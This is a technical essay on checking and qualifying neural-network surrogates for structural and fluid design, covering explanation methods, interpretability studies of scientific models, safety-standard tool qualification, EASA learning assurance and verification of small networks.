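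For the metal, SHAP attributed 68% of the influence to plastic strain, the part of the deformation that remains after unloading, and 32% to total strain. The paper presents this as evidence that the network had learned how the metal's history affects its stress. But in the law behind the data, the stress is *E*(*ε* − *ε*ᵖ), where *ε* is the total strain and *ε*ᵖ the plastic strain. Their coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the formula alone gives no reason to expect plastic strain to have about twice the influence. A better test would compare the network's percentages with those SHAP gives for the law itself on the same data. The network's inputs also include the plastic strain from the previous step. If the developers supplied the history this way, the result does not show that the network inferred it from the loading.

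The third network had three layers, which Pati and Mallikarjunaiah matched to fast, moderate and slow loss of memory in the material. They measured memory loss with a slope that becomes more negative as memory fades faster. The slopes were −11.93, −12.09 and −11.89, all within 2% of each other. The middle layer, labelled moderate, forgets fastest on this measure, so the labels fit the physics of the material better than they fit the slopes.

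The study's subtitle includes the word "validation", but the study contains no comparison with a real material. It acknowledges that it used only noise-free synthetic data and loading in one direction, and it recommends experimental data for future work.

### Extracting a readable formula

Engineers can also run a network on many inputs and fit a formula to its outputs. For the network that gave 1.67 millimetres at 1 metre and 6.67 at 2 metres, they might fit *δ* = *kL*ⁿ, where *δ* is the deflection. The fit gives *n* = 2, and a reviewer can recognise the wrong exponent as they could in the code.

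The formula describes the network only over the range of the fit. If the network follows *L*³ up to 1.5 metres and something else beyond that, a fit to the shorter beams will look perfect. The auditor should ask for the largest difference between the formula and the network across the whole intended range, because an average can hide a large local error. If that difference is small enough for the design decision, the firm may be able to replace the network with the formula, which a reviewer can read in full.

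Pati and Mallikarjunaiah extracted formulas from their rubber network by fitting two textbook laws to its predictions. Fitting one of these, the Mooney–Rivlin law, gave values of 0.329 and 0.0923 for its two constants. They describe these values as a close match to the true constants, but they had drawn both constants for the training data from between 0.2 and 1.0, and 0.0923 is outside that range. They also scaled all variables to between 0 and 1, which may explain the mismatch, but if so, the fitted values are not the constants of the original material. Fitting a law with two constants always produces two numbers, even if the law describes the network poorly.

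The law printed in the paper also seems to contain an error. It gives the stress as 2(*C*₁ + *C*₂/*λ*)(*λ* − *λ*⁻²), where *λ* is the stretch and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two constants. The paper calls this the Cauchy stress, which is the force divided by the current area of the stretched material, but the standard formula for that stress has *λ*² − *λ*⁻¹ in the last bracket. The printed formula gives the force divided by the original area, a stress smaller by a factor of *λ*. At a stretch of 1.6, the top of the range in the study, the Cauchy stress is 60% higher than the printed formula gives. This may be only a wrong label. But if someone used the network's output as Cauchy stress, the low test error and the correlation of 0.97 would not reveal the problem, because both compare the network with the same formula. A reader can quickly find the missing factor by checking the formula against a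 textbook, as with the *L*² in the cantilever program.

### Building physical laws into the network

Developers can write some of the physics as ordinary code and leave only the rest to the network. For a cantilever of length *L* with a load *P* at distance *a* from the fixed end, the tip deflection is (*PL*³/*EI*) · *g*(*a*/*L*), where *g* is the same function for every such beam. The developers train the network to compute *g*, and a line of code multiplies the result by *PL*³/(*EI*). Doubling *L* while keeping *a*/*L* fixed then multiplies the computed deflection by eight, whatever the network's weights are. A wrong power of *L* could appear only in the line of code, where a reviewer can find it.

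Building in a law guarantees the form of the answer, but the network can still get *g* wrong. For a load at the tip, *g* should be one third. If the network returns 0.25, every predicted deflection for that loading is 25% too low.

Similar methods can guarantee other properties. If the fixed curve in each unit always rises and none of the weights is negative, the output can never fall when an input rises. A surrogate with this design could not predict a lower stress for a heavier load. An auditor can confirm this with a short script that checks the sign of every weight. This is one of the rare cases in which inspecting the weights is enough to answer an engineering question. The rubber model written for Radioss derives the stress from the stored energy, which guarantees that stretching the material and returning it to its original shape creates no energy, whatever the weights are.

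Physics-informed neural networks use a weaker method, in which the training program adds a penalty when the output violates a stated equation, such as the balance of forces. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah say this approach needs much less data but has difficulty with complex shapes and some kinds of equation. The penalty reduces violations at the points where the training program checks for them, but guarantees nothing elsewhere. An auditor can establish a built-in property by reading a few lines of code, but has to test the effect of a penalty or, for some networks, prove it from the finished weights.

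*Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues, 2026) lists hybrids of physics and machine learning among the promising directions for the field. These hybrids are easier to audit because they move part of the tool back into readable code. But the built-in law must suit the use. The *L*³ rule leaves out the deflection caused by shear, which is considerable in short, deep beams. A network that can adjust only *g*(*a*/*L*) cannot correct this for beams of every depth, however good its training data.

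### Tracing internal features

Some researchers study large scientific models by recording their activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as the network runs. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a few "features" at a time, chosen from a large set. They then look for features that are active when a known physical event occurs.

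MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, did this for GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model with 36.7 million weights. Among 4,096 features, they found one that was active around tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector it had an F1 score of 0.48, where a score of 1 means no missed cyclones and no false alarms. The best single unit scored 0.01. Since cyclones cover only about one in 10,000 points of the model's grid, 0.48 is far better than chance, but the feature still captures only part of how GraphCast represents cyclones. Other features followed the layout of the model's grid and often had little to do with the weather. An auditor would want to know about these because they suggest where the model's design might distort its forecasts.

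Results for engineering flows are less impressive. In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) studied a surrogate for flow around a cylinder. They selected the mesh points where the chosen features were most active and found that 70% of them fell in the 10% of the mesh with the strongest swirling motion, compared with 10% of points chosen at random. But ranking the points by the overall size of their activations, without using any features, gave 64%, so most of the agreement with the physics did not depend on the features.

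Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, had more trouble with Walrus, a model of fluid-like motion with 1.3 billion weights. Its developers have published its code, weights and data sources. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald chose a simple flow from its training data, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, and compared 22,528 features with the total amount of swirl. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85, but about 10% of the features passed the threshold for a significant correlation (a figure caption gives 6%), so the threshold did little to identify the features that matter. Patterns that looked physical early in the flow often faded or changed later. The researchers could not tell whether Walrus or their method caused this.

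They also compared Walrus's outputs directly with the numerical simulation. Over a single time step, the difference was invisible to the eye, but the distribution of energy across scales showed that Walrus produced too much small-scale structure. The study of features could not establish the cause of this error. For now, an auditor can use internal features to decide what to test next, but not as evidence that a model has learned the right physics.

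### Explanations that persuade without being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network does, but engineers may be persuaded by one because it agrees with what they already know about the physics. In the earlier example of the firm whose deeper beams were always heavier, suppose instead that the surrogate uses weight and ignores depth. Conditional SHAP still divides the credit equally between them. An engineer sees depth credited with a large influence on deflection, as it should be, and approves the surrogate. The firm then designs a deep beam with large openings in its web, which make it much lighter. The surrogate treats it as a shallow beam and gets the deflection badly wrong.

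The engineer could have discovered this by changing the depth alone and finding that the prediction stayed the same. The basic test of an explanation's faithfulness is to change whatever it identifies as important and see whether the output changes. MacMillan and Ouellette applied this test inside GraphCast. The model forecast stronger storms when they amplified the cyclone feature and weaker storms when they weakened it. This is much better evidence than the F1 score because it shows that the feature affects the forecast, but it does not rule out that GraphCast also predicts cyclones in other ways. The test can also mislead if the change produces an input unlike anything in the training data, since the network may respond to it differently than to a realistic one.

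Another test repeats the analysis on an untrained network with random weights. If the explanation looks the same, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. MacMillan and Ouellette found features with daily and seasonal rhythms in an untrained GraphCast as well as in the trained one. Those rhythms were already in the weather data, so finding them in the trained model is not evidence of learning. The trained model's features did appear more closely related to atmospheric events, but MacMillan and Ouellette made that comparison by eye.

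Auditors could also test an explanation method on a model with a deliberate error, such as the *L*² program or a network trained on its results. If the method gives no sign that the dependence on length is wrong, its failure to find problems in a real surrogate is weak evidence that the surrogate has none. None of these tests shows that the network is accurate, because an explanation can faithfully describe an inaccurate model.

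### The dispute over readable models

Some researchers think that high-stakes uses require models that people can read from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argued that a simple explanation of a complex model has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it. She also argued that for many problems with well-chosen inputs, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cite her paper when they urge caution about what large physics models have learned. They suggest that starting with simpler models may be better than trying to decode a large one afterwards.

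The opposing view is that tested performance is enough, as it is for the fitted formulas engineers already use. Palar and colleagues are sympathetic to explanation methods, but say the main concern in engineering design is whether a model is accurate and reliable enough. They also warn against confusing explanation with validation.

They add that a readable model can behave in ways nobody can foresee. Their example is the Lorenz system, a set of short equations with chaotic solutions. This is a good objection to the idea that readable models are always understandable, but a weaker one to reading models to find mistakes, because a reviewer who cannot predict the solution can still notice a wrong sign in the equations.

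Much of the disagreement depends on whether an accurate readable model exists for the task. One often exists when there is one output and a few inputs, and Palar and colleagues accept that a simple model is sometimes accurate enough to make a complex one unnecessary. But nobody has a short formula for the pressure at 100,000 points on an arbitrary car body. If only readable models were allowed, the engineer would have to use the solver for that task, which would be slower, and would probably examine fewer designs.

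The two sides also disagree about how much testing can achieve. A defender of testing can point out that testing a second beam length would have exposed the error in the cantilever example with almost no extra effort. This argument is weaker for tools with many inputs, because tests can cover only a tiny share of the combinations. Those are also the tools for which a readable replacement is hardest to find.

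A sensible policy would be to try a readable model first and use a network only if its extra accuracy or speed matters to the design. The network then needs the same extra tests and checks as any other tool that can't be inspected. Rudin's argument for readable models is strongest where nobody will make those checks, for example when a surrogate rejects thousands of load cases that no engineer will look at again. Regulators who ask for explainability could reasonably treat such cases differently, since an attribution chart helps much less there than a formula someone can read.

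## Qualifying a tool by its use, tests and development record

Most engineers have never read the source code of their design tools, and few vendors would let them. Regulated industries faced this problem long before neural networks arrived, and they responded with qualification, a formal finding that people may rely on a tool for a stated use in safety-related work. The assessor examines what people use the tool for, how it performs in tests and the record of how its developers built it. Only the review of the development record assumes that somebody wrote the tool as code, so assessors can apply much of the procedure to a learned component.

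### Tool classes in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, covers software tools, mostly compilers, code generators and test programs. *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, describes the 2011 edition's procedure. A firm first works out how much confidence it needs in each tool, then qualifies only the tools that require qualification.

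The firm gives each tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if no error in the tool could put a fault into the safety-related product or hide one that is already there. Otherwise it is TI2, and the firm must also choose TI2 if it cannot answer the question. Tool error detection is TD1 if the firm has high confidence that its process will prevent the tool's errors or catch the wrong output. It is TD2 if that confidence is medium and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

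| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TD1 stands for the best detection. TCL3 marks a tool whose errors could do harm and might well go unnoticed, so the firm needs the most evidence about it. A higher TCL therefore doesn't mean a more trustworthy tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

For the higher levels, the standard lists four methods: showing that people have already used the tool successfully in similar conditions, assessing how its developers worked, testing it, or choosing a tool developed to a safety standard. For the most hazardous functions, it recommends the last two more strongly than the others. It calls the testing "validation", although the tests compare the tool with its own requirements, which most engineers would call verification.

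Whether a tool's errors are detected depends on the surrounding process, so the same tool can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Slotosch and colleagues give the example of a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. If it mistranslates the product's code, the tests will very likely reveal the error, because a test program compares the product's outputs with reference values. But the same compiler also translates the test program, and an error there could spoil the comparison and let a fault in the product go undetected.

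They also applied the method to a chain of 37 tools that a firm used to write automotive software. They identified 136 separate uses and listed what could go wrong in each. Under the firm's existing process, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. The firm then added some checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, such as having someone read a log of the commands sent to the compiler. Ten of the 11 tools dropped to TCL1 because the process around them had improved.

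Slotosch and colleagues estimated that this approach would take about 60 days of work, compared with 120 under a ready-made classification that would have left 12 tools to qualify. The saving also gives firms a reason to rate their own checks generously. Checking a log for wrong commands works only if the reader pays attention, and the paper does not report how often the new checks caught an error. Several of its authors work for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis.

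### One surrogate in two processes

ISO 26262 does not cover tools that size metal parts, but its reasoning applies to them too. Suppose a firm is designing an aluminium bracket to hold a car's battery. The stress must stay below 250 megapascals in each of 400 load cases, such as hard braking or hitting a pothole. A solver takes 15 minutes for each load case. A surrogate trained on earlier runs of the solver estimates the stress in a fraction of a second.

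The firm might use the surrogate to search thousands of shapes and propose the lightest one it predicts will pass. A qualified solver then runs all 400 load cases on the proposed shape, which takes 100 hours. If the surrogate predicted a peak stress of 230 megapascals and the true value is 270, the solver's results show that the stress is over the limit, and the engineer rejects the shape. The impact is TI2, because an unchecked error could end up in the car. Detection is TD1, because the solver checks every accepted shape under every load case. The surrogate is therefore at TCL1.

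Now suppose that an engineer draws the bracket and the firm can't spare 100 hours. The surrogate ranks the 400 load cases, and the solver runs only the 20 with the highest predicted stress. For braking in a tight bend, the surrogate predicts 180 megapascals, but the true value is again 270. The twentieth case on the list has a predicted stress of 210, so the solver never runs the braking case. It runs its 20 cases correctly, the highest result is 240, and the engineer approves a bracket that is too weak. The impact is still TI2, but detection is TD3, so the surrogate is at TCL3.

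Both processes use the same file of weights, and the surrogate's error on its test data is the same in both. A rule that Slotosch and colleagues use in their analysis explains the difference. A later step can catch an earlier tool's error only if it receives some output from that tool. For the case of braking in a bend, nothing reaches the solver. The ends of the tricell walls in Sleipner A went unexamined in much the same way.

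The firm could detect more surrogate errors by running the solver on 20 randomly chosen cases from the remaining 380. If the surrogate is badly wrong about 38 of them, the sample has about an 89% chance of including at least one. If it is badly wrong about only one, such as a missed worst case, the chance is about 5%. Applying a rough hand formula to all 400 cases would be a better check here, provided the formula is accurate enough to reveal a stress 50% above the surrogate's prediction.

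Checking proposed shapes with the solver cannot reveal errors that the surrogate shares with it, such as those from an unsuitable mesh around the bolt holes, because the surrogate was trained on the same solver's results. Slotosch and colleagues warn of a similar problem with compilers from different vendors that contain the same purchased component. The firm has to deal with shared errors when it qualifies the solver and checks the mesh.

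### Tool classes in aviation and in IEC 61508

In aviation, DO-178C requires a firm to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The tool receives a level from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is and whether the tool could insert an error or only fail to detect one. Its companion document, DO-330, sets out the qualification work for each level. Slotosch and colleagues point out that, unlike in ISO 26262, a good chance of catching a tool's error elsewhere does not lower the level.

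For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires a checking tool to be qualified one level higher if the firm uses its results to justify skipping other work. By analogy, this would apply to a surrogate used to avoid running the solver on 380 load cases.

IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety systems, sorts tools by what they produce. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot affect the finished program. A T2 tool is used for testing or checking, so it can miss an error but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that becomes part of the program. According to Slotosch and colleagues, a firm rates each tool in isolation and cannot avoid qualifying a T3 tool.

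Applying this scheme to the bracket would reverse the ranking of the two uses. A surrogate that proposes shapes would be like a T3 tool, because its output becomes the product. One that selects load cases would be like a T2 tool, because it can only fail to reveal a weakness. This order seems wrong for design tools, since the solver checks every proposed shape but nobody checks the omitted load cases. A scheme that accounts for later checks is therefore probably the better model for learned components.

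In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed a way to decide whether approved organisations need to qualify the AI tools they use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

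### Dedication in the nuclear industry

American nuclear rules treat design software much like a pump or a valve. If the software is safety-related, its supplier must work under a nuclear quality assurance programme that meets Appendix B of the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 50. Few software vendors do; the alternative is dedication, the procedure in 10 CFR Part 21 for accepting a commercial product for safety-related use. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Plant Engineering* (2013) is a guideline for applying dedication to design and analysis software.

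Whether a program needs dedication depends first on whether somebody independently verifies its output every time. If an engineer checks each result by hand, with a comparable proven program, or with published data, the firm is not relying on the program alone, and the program does not count as safety-related. A test can also serve as verification, as when a laboratory shakes a prototype to check its earthquake resistance, which will reveal design flaws caused by a faulty program.

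EPRI explains the rule with a machine shop. Nobody needs to prove that the drill bit was good if inspectors measure every finished part, but if they cannot, the shop has to make sure that the machine and its cutting tools always produce the right shape. Dedicating a program is like checking the machine. If the bracket in the earlier example were a pipe support in a reactor, the surrogate that proposed shapes would need no dedication as long as the solver ran every load case. The surrogate that chose the load cases would need it, and so would the solver in both processes if nobody verified its results.

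A firm that dedicates a program first identifies what the program does for safety and how it could fail. EPRI's examples of failures include arithmetic errors, faulty connections with other software and use outside the intended purpose. The firm then selects critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance of safe performance once verified, and sets a criterion for each. For a pipe-stress program, one criterion might be agreement within 2% with known solutions for every pipe diameter in the plant. Other criteria cover the exact version of the program, the range of valid inputs and the quality of the development process.

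There are four acceptance methods, which the firm can combine:

1. Test and inspect the program after delivery.
2. Survey the supplier to see whether its quality controls work in practice.
3. Witness the work at the supplier's premises while it is under way.
4. Review the past performance of the supplier and the program.

Firms may have to rely mainly on tests, because a commercial vendor may refuse access to its development work or may have finished that work years earlier.

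Experts have to decide whether a program suits the job before dedication, because dedication does not establish this. A program that calculates elastic stresses correctly could pass dedication and still be the wrong choice for a pipe that will deform permanently. EPRI also expects the firm to apply the guideline again when it updates a program or wants to use it for something new.

### The NRC's endorsement and its critics

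In July 2015, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft guide endorsing EPRI's methods. *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide (DG)-1305* gives the NRC's position in more detail. The staff consider the methods acceptable for meeting the rules on dedication of design and analysis programs, but a firm may use other methods if it can justify them. The endorsement does not cover programs installed in the plant.

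P. Lynne Valdez, a software quality specialist who had worked on the first version of the guideline, urged the NRC not to endorse it. She thought it borrowed too much from the hardware procedure. She also complained that some of the critical characteristics in its worked examples, such as "completeness" and "correctness", were too vague to test. The NRC replied that these were only illustrations and that the guideline gave more specific ones elsewhere.

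That was a fair reply for a program that implements a published method, because "correct" can mean agreement with the method. The objection is stronger for a surrogate, which has no equation of its own, so a firm has to say what the surrogate should agree with, how closely, over which inputs, and whether the limit applies to the average or the largest error.

Another commenter, Robert Martin, wanted the guide to call for explicit limits of use in a program's instructions, based partly on the range of the tests. The NRC declined, because it does not dictate how detailed a firm's instructions should be. Martin's proposal would be especially useful for surrogates. A network trained on brackets 4 to 10 millimetres thick will return a plausible stress for one 2 millimetres thick, and the user cannot tell from that number that the bracket is outside the training range.

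### Dedicating a learned component

Some critical characteristics are as easy to verify for a network as for ordinary software. A firm can confirm the units and format of the inputs, and can identify the exact file of weights by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. It can also test accuracy, though deciding how many tests are enough is much harder.

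EPRI's characteristics for dependability are less useful. They include whether programmers followed coding rules and whether the code is short and legible. An assessor can learn little about a set of weights from these, or from structural coverage, which is the share of a program's statements or decisions that its tests have exercised. The surrounding code can meet such criteria while the network inside it is inaccurate.

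The supplier's record also covers less than it used to. With products such as Ansys's SimAI Pro, the vendor supplies the training program and the customer trains the network on its own simulations. A survey of the vendor could show that the training program is well made, but it would not cover the customer's data. Past performance among other users is also poor evidence about a new network, because each user has trained a different one. The firm that trains the surrogate is therefore one of its developers and needs its own development record.

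### Learning assurance

For hand-written code, the development record lets an assessor trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to lines of code and a test. A neural network has no line of code that implements a requirement such as "predict stress within 10%". That behaviour comes from the data and the training, so much of the assessor's evidence has to come from records of both.

EASA calls such evidence learning assurance. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency introduced the idea to address the difficulty of guaranteeing that a model trained on sampled data will perform adequately on unseen data. Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021) quotes a later EASA report that compares training a network with compiling code. Everything from the data to the specialised hardware can influence the result of training,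 which is another reason to keep detailed records.

Aircraft developers traditionally draw their process as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side runs up through tests of the parts and then the whole. For machine learning, EASA uses a W. Its first V covers the work from requirements through data and training to a tested model, and its second covers implementing that model in the software that will run it. The bracket surrogate can illustrate the main steps, which EASA set out in its first guidance on the subject.

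The developers first write requirements for the learned component and define the conditions in which it must work. For the surrogate, they might require the predicted peak stress to be within 10% of the solver's for brackets made of one aluminium alloy, 4 to 10 millimetres thick, under loads of up to 20 kilonewtons. If the surrogate will choose load cases, they should also set a separate limit on underestimates, because underestimating the stress can hide a weak bracket.

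The next requirements concern the data. The developers decide which thicknesses, shapes and loads the examples must cover, how fine the mesh must be and how they will check the solver's results. They also have to keep the test data separate from the training data, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the firm has 5,000 solver runs, covering 500 brackets with ten load cases each. If it sets aside 500 runs at random for testing, almost every one will involve a bracket that also appears in the training data. The test then measures how well the surrogate handles new loads on those brackets. To test it on new brackets, the firm has to set aside all ten runs for each of 50 brackets.

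Data provenance is the record of where each example came from. For a solver run, it should include the solver version, the mesh, the settings and the person responsible. If the vendor announces that one release miscalculated stresses around bolts, the firm needs this record to tell which examples are wrong, so that it can repeat those runs and retrain the surrogate.

Before training, the developers choose the form of the network, the measure of error that training will reduce and the rule for stopping. They record these choices, the software versions and the random numbers that set the starting weights. They then train the network, perhaps many times with different settings, and use a separate set of examples to choose one of the results. They run the chosen network on the test data. Its score is a fair estimate of its performance only if they did not use those data to choose it. If they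 train 20 networks and keep the one with the best test score, that score is probably due partly to luck.

The implementation step turns the trained model into the version engineers will use. This version may run in another programming language or store numbers less precisely to save time. In the common 16-bit format, for example, a stress of 251.3 becomes 251.25. One such rounding is harmless, but a network makes many. The developers therefore repeat the tests on the implemented version, inside the design program, and check that its results match those of the original model.

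The process ends with an independent review of the data and training, and a final check of the learned component against its requirements. The reviewer might notice that the thinnest bracket in the data was 5 millimetres thick, although the requirements cover brackets as thin as 4 millimetres. The average error on the test data would not reveal this, because the test data would have the same gap.

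### Retraining and change control

Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it can make some predictions worse even when the average error falls. Suppose a firm retrains its surrogate with 1,000 additional runs and the average error falls from 4% to 3%. The error for brackets less than 5 millimetres thick might have risen from 5% to 15%, but these brackets are too rare to affect the average much. The firm would find this only if it compared the old and new versions separately for each kind of bracket.

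A retrained surrogate should therefore count as a new version that has to pass all the tests again, which is how EPRI's guideline treats a revised program. The firm has to keep the old weights and data so that it can establish which version produced a given calculation. It also needs new test examples from time to time, because developers who see the results of the same test after every retraining will gradually adapt the network to it, even if they never train on those examples.

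A tool that kept learning from each new project could not meet these conditions, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A design office can easily keep to learned AI by freezing the weights between scheduled retrainings.

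### The rules in late 2026

Most of the new rules are still drafts, and most concern AI inside aircraft and vehicles. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. EASA did not list this second proposal in its September paper.

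In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance beyond ordinary machine learning to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and more advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August. For 2024 to 2027, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a separate line of work on trustworthy AI tools, which may be more relevant to makers of design software.

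SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-related systems, the target then slipped to the end of 2026. The FAA's roadmap also relies on industry standards, so the delay matters in both the United States and Europe.

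In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification on AI safety for road vehicles, which covers AI in the vehicle's own systems. A draft of ISO 22440 is more relevant to design offices because, according to ELISA, one of its appendices covers the classification and qualification of AI tools.

The NRC published a strategic plan for AI in September 2025 and held a public workshop on 15 September 2026, partly about regulatory questions raised by AI in the nuclear sector. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 29 October 2026, lists both among the agency's accomplishments but includes no new rule or guide. The agency has also begun to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", under an executive order of 29 September, so its recent documents may use either term. For now, a firm that wants to rely on a surrogate in nuclear design would presumably have to work from the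 2013 dedication guideline, which EPRI did not write with neural networks in mind.

### Can a good process show that a model is good?

Critics of learning assurance can object that a well-run process may still produce a bad network. Suppose two developers follow every step with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Their records are practically identical, but one surrogate is accurate everywhere and the other badly underestimates the stress in brackets with two holes close together. An assessor who read only the records could not tell which surrogate was accurate.

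Experience with ordinary software supports the objection. Formal quality assurance did not catch the errors in Sleipner A, and the fault rate Hatton found in working programs was unrelated to how critical the programs were. Verification is a further difficulty with learned components. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports that critics accept EASA's general process but consider some of its objectives impossible to verify and others verifiable only by experiment.

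In an early trial of the process, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a method in line with EASA's guidance to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The method produced a more detailed description of the operating conditions than earlier work on the same problem. The added detail should help people write better tests, but it does not show that the resulting network was safer.

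Defenders of learning assurance can reply that EASA does not ask anyone to accept a model on its paperwork alone, since the W includes tests of both the trained model and the implemented one. But judging those tests also requires the records. A test error of 3% means little if the same brackets were in the training data, if the developers chose the best of 20 networks by that score, or if the office installed a different file. Nobody can detect these problems from the score alone. A safety case of the kind the National Academies describe would use the records to support the claim that the test was fair, and the test results to support the claim about accuracy.

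This is a good reply, but the two developers still have identical records. An assessor can tell their surrogates apart only by examining the networks or their results, and a test reveals the fault only if it includes a bracket with two holes close together. The assessor can ask whether the data requirements covered closely spaced holes, but if nobody thought of them, the developers may have followed the process perfectly and still left the error in place. EASA sponsored a project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, which studied how developers can judge whether their data are complete and representative. EASA describes the result as a grid for selecting suitable methods. Such methods can show that a known kind of bracket is missing from the data, but they are less help with features that nobody has listed.

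## Verifying a network against a specification

A test can only show how a surrogate behaves on the brackets somebody thought to include. Verification ideally covers every input a program may receive. Engineers get close to this for written code with careful records and well-chosen tests. They can sometimes prove that a small network has a property for every input, but only if somebody can write that property down.

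### Tracing and covering written code

Suppose a structural program must report a column as failing if its load exceeds the Euler load or its slenderness (its length relative to its thickness) exceeds 200. The developers give this requirement a number and record which lines of code implement it and which tests check it. This traceability works in both directions, so they can find requirements that no code implements and also code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody asked for.

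Structural coverage then shows how much of the code the tests have exercised. A single overloaded column is enough to run the statement that reports a failure. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C sets a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition in a decision, the tests must show that it can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. The column rule has two conditions and needs three tests:

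| Load above the Euler load | Slenderness above 200 | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Passes |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails |

The first two tests differ only in the load, and the first and third only in the slenderness. Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement says "or". A tester who tried only a column that met neither condition and a column that met both would see both outcomes of the decision, each of them correct, and miss the mistake. The second and third tests in the table would expose it.

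Full coverage doesn't mean that the code is correct. The cantilever program with *L*² in place of *L*³ contains no decisions, so one test covers it completely, and that test would pass if the beam were 1 metre long, because *L*² and *L*³ would then be equal. Coverage is mainly useful for finding code that nobody has tested.

A solver can follow its specification line by line and still be inaccurate, so developers also run it on problems with known solutions. If textbook problems are too simple, developers can construct a harder one. They choose a pattern of displacements, substitute it into the equations to find the load that would cause it, and give the solver that load. The solver should return the chosen pattern, with an error that shrinks at a known rate as the mesh gets finer. With the simplest elements, halving their size should cut the error in the displacements to about a quarter.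 If the error falls from 4% to only 2%, the program probably has a bug, even if 2% would be accurate enough for the job.

Surrogates have no good equivalent of this last test. Their developers can double the training data and see whether the error falls, but no comparable theory predicts how far it should fall.

### Covering the units of a network

The code that runs a network is short. It multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function in each unit. In the most common design, this function is max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the program's only decision is whether *z* is above zero. Since almost any input makes *z* positive in some units and negative in others, one or two tests usually achieve full coverage, even by the MC/DC standard. Those tests would achieve the same coverage on an untrained network with random weights as on an accurate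 surrogate, because both run the same code.

Researchers therefore tried counting units instead of statements. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test has activated, for instance by making the unit's output greater than zero. In the small cantilever network, tests on beams between 0.9 and 1.1 metres long might well activate all 20 units and still miss the error at 2 metres. A stricter measure could count combinations of active and inactive units, but 20 units have about a million of them.

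*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason to doubt coverage measures adapted from software. Neurons lack the clear meaning that program variables have, and layers do not correspond to statements, so these measures may be unrelated to the properties the tests are meant to check. This argument is based on the design of the measures, and they may still have a modest use. If no test activates a certain unit, the tests may be missing some kind of input, but a high coverage score is not evidence of accuracy.

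### Bounding a small network by hand

Formal verification considers all the inputs in a range at once. A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Let the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method treats the two units as unrelated and allows both to equal 1 at once.

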